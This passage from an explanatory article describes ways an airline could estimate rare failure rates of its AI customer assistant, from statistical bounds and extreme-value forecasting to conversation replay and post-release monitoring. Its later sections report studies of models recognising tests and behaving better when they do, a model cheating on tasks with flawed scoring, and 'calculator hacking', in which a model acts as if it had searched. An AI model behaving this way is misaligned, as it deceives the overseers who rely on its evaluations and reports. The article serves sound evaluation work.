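For 2,000 tests, that is about 11 percentage points, far larger than the 0.7% estimate itself. The margin is this wide because the guarantee has to allow for the worst possible mix, and the typical error is much smaller. Treating the 14 as an ordinary random count gives a range of roughly 0.4% to 1.2%. The airline could use that range to plan further testing, but it shouldn't present it as a guarantee.

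A tester can also apply the idea to the subjects customers raise. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing estimation from situations that are missing from a system's data to those with too few examples to rely on. The airline could sort old messages by subject and estimate the share of traffic on subjects with fewer than ten tests. If that share is 40%, a clean run provides little evidence about how the system will handle that 40% of messages.

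### Forecasts from the worst results

A request that would fail once in a thousand replies can pass a single test, just like one that would never fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that haven't happened yet. They estimate each request's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, then examine how the highest chances grow as the number of requests increases.

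Jones and colleagues convert each chance *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). According to the statistics of extreme values, the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests, under fairly general conditions. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

Suppose the airline measures the first two values below. The rest follow from the line.

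| Number of requests | Failure chance of the worst request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The base-10 logarithm of the failure chance goes from −4 in the first row to −3 in the second, which is three quarters of the size. Multiplying by three quarters again at each later step gives forecasts of −2.25, −1.69 and −1.27. In a million conversations, the airline should expect at least one request that the assistant fails about once in 20 tries, although no request in the test had a failure chance close to that.

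Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they make a developer overconfident. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

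Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other harmful replies. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies and also produced fairly accurate forecasts. The method depends on only ten results, so one unusual request can shift the line. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, so extending the line from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would be much riskier.

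To detect a 0.01% failure rate by ordinary sampling, a tester needs tens of thousands of replies to each request. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it.

For example, suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the estimated rate is (100 / 2,000) / 500 = 0.01%. Using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling. An airline that rents its model can't do this, because the technique requires access to the model's internals.

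*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates the chance of an extreme result using only prompts and replies. The program starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, and generates similar ones. It then repeats the process with a higher threshold. If each of three rounds keeps the worst 10%, and 30% of the last group exceeds the level considered dangerous, the estimated chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03%. Using as few as 200 prompts, the program estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced extremely long replies.

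These prompts come from a mathematical formula, not from customers. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but don't estimate real failure rates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that red teaming can't supply those rates either.

### Tests that the developer has seen

All these calculations depend on the test being a fair sample of later use. It no longer is once a developer trains the model on the test prompts, which can happen when they are public. A clean run then shows that the model can handle those prompts, but the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to other prompts.

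An airline can cause the same problem without training anything. Suppose the assistant fails 40 of the 600 refund prompts, and an employee edits its instructions until all 600 pass. Some of the edits will help with new questions, but others may fix only the wording the employee saw. The clean run is therefore no longer a fair test, so the airline should set aside a few hundred prompts that nobody uses while editing.

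Developers also take this problem seriously in tests of ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen some of the older flaws, so it built a new version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026.

Public tests also become so easy that they no longer separate good models from better ones. Wang and colleagues compare a Claude Opus model and a Qwen Plus model, which scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a science benchmark. On a harder version, their scores differed by over 20 percentage points. Two assistants that both pass all 600 refund prompts could differ just as much on harder questions.

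To avoid this ceiling, Wang and colleagues search for prompts that a model passes about half the time. They try each prompt 40 times and use the results of nine reference models to place its difficulty on a common scale. A new model's position on the scale shows how hard a prompt has to be before the model starts to fail. The airline could use this approach to compare two models, but would still need ordinary prompts to estimate how often customers will see a failure.

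Even prompts taken from real conversations can be unrepresentative if testers choose them for their difficulty. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether results from real ChatGPT prompts that had previously led OpenAI's models to misbehave could predict which kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common after a new release. For kinds whose rate changed by at least half, the predicted direction was correct 54% of the time, little better than chance.

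### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it notices it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of ordinary tests as tests, and 5.38% of the real conversations. It often relied on the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

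Models' written reasoning can also mention being tested without prompting. In tests for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that it was probably in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. Reasoning about how a grader or overseer would judge the work was much more common, at 62% to 76% in these tests and 0.12% in real use.

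The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has a section on this kind of reasoning. In it, OpenAI also advises readers to consider the test results together with the evidence of evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent faced a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially changed its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. For example, an agent might continue despite a warning because it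 thinks the test rewards persistence.

A developer would worry more about the opposite error, in which a model behaves better during a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that told the model the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring.

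The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. They fit fairly well with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line revealed both that the assistant was being tested and what the test measured. But the two studies don't give the airline a simple way to correct its test results, which could be too good or too bad depending on what the assistant infers the test is about.

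The airline can at least remove the obvious clues that a conversation is a test. A customer called "Test User" who has no past bookings and asks for exactly $100 doesn't look real. The airline could mix test conversations with real ones, ask a model to tell them apart, and see which details it relies on. If the model still recognises nearly every test, the results are weaker evidence about how the assistant will treat real customers.

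### Fresh prompts and real conversations

Private prompts, like those of MLCommons and Gray Swan, are harder to train on, but they may still be unrealistic. The model's provider also sees the airline's private prompts whenever the airline runs them, so the airline should check whether the contract allows the provider to train on them.

Refreshing the tests helps with both problems. Before each release, an employee could write 200 new prompts based on the previous month's messages. After the airline has used them to decide whether to release, it can add them to the regression tests and use a new set for the next release.

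Williams and colleagues go further and replay real conversations. An airline could follow the same steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and remove personal details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the customer's messages.
3. Have the new version of the assistant write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of failure and count the known kinds.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

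The last step is unusual and valuable because it shows whether the test predicted anything. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts on the same kinds of forbidden content. The replays also looked much more like real use to GPT-5.2 than ordinary tests did.

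Predicting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method beat a no-change baseline in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better on average. It did best in the categories where rates changed most.

The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the replay and the live system. The method would have found this behaviour before it first appeared with GPT-5.1's release, but the later forecast shows that a method able to find a failure can still misjudge how often it will occur.

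Tools are the main difficulty in replaying conversations with an assistant that can act. The airline can't let the assistant send real refunds during a replay, and the booking system has changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses, based on the original conversation, past examples, a copy of the relevant files and read-only access to some services. In pairs of one real and one simulated continuation, a judging model mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra information, it did so only 11.6% of the time. These were coding tasks inside OpenAI, so a simulated payment service would need its own check.

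A company without past conversations can start with public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, for each of three models. Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An airline would probably get better estimates from its old customer emails than from public conversations.

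Replays are least useful for rare failures and new features. Williams and colleagues point out that a million replayed conversations are unlikely to include a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. If the new assistant can also rebook flights, old conversations won't show how customers will use that feature or how attackers might exploit it.

They suggest taking extra samples of risky conversations and then correcting for their true frequency. Suppose 1% of the airline's customers ask for a refund to a different card, and the assistant handles 1,000 such conversations without sending money to the wrong person. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% for those conversations and 0.3% × 1% = 0.003% for all traffic. A random sample would need 100,000 clean conversations to give the same bound. The calculation assumes the failure never happens in the other 99% of conversations.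 The airline could enforce this by letting the tool refund only the original card in those conversations.

### Counting after release

Live traffic comes from real customers, so nobody has to imitate them, and it eventually provides more conversations than testing can. The airline could first offer the new assistant to 1% of its customers. If that means 100 conversations a day, a month without failures gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. Expanding to all customers would bring 10,000 conversations a day, enough to reach 3 million in 300 days.

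These conversations count only if the airline can tell whether they failed. It can check every refund against its payment records, but it might read only a small sample of replies for invented rules. If employees read 50 replies a day for a month and find none, the bound on the rate of invented rules is 3/1,500, or 0.2%, however many customers used the assistant.

Monitoring can also provide a warning before the first serious failure. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest chance of failure among live requests. The airline could pick the most worrying requests each day, send each one many times to a copy of the assistant, and check whether the highest failure rate is rising.

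The count of failure-free conversations has to start again whenever the assistant changes in a way that could affect the failure. A bound on the failure rate from 300 days of conversations applies to the version that handled them, and few companies keep the same model and instructions that long. The airline will probably never have direct evidence that its assistant invents rules in only one in a million conversations. Refund limits are easier to check, because a programmer can inspect and test the code that enforces them without waiting for 3 million customers.
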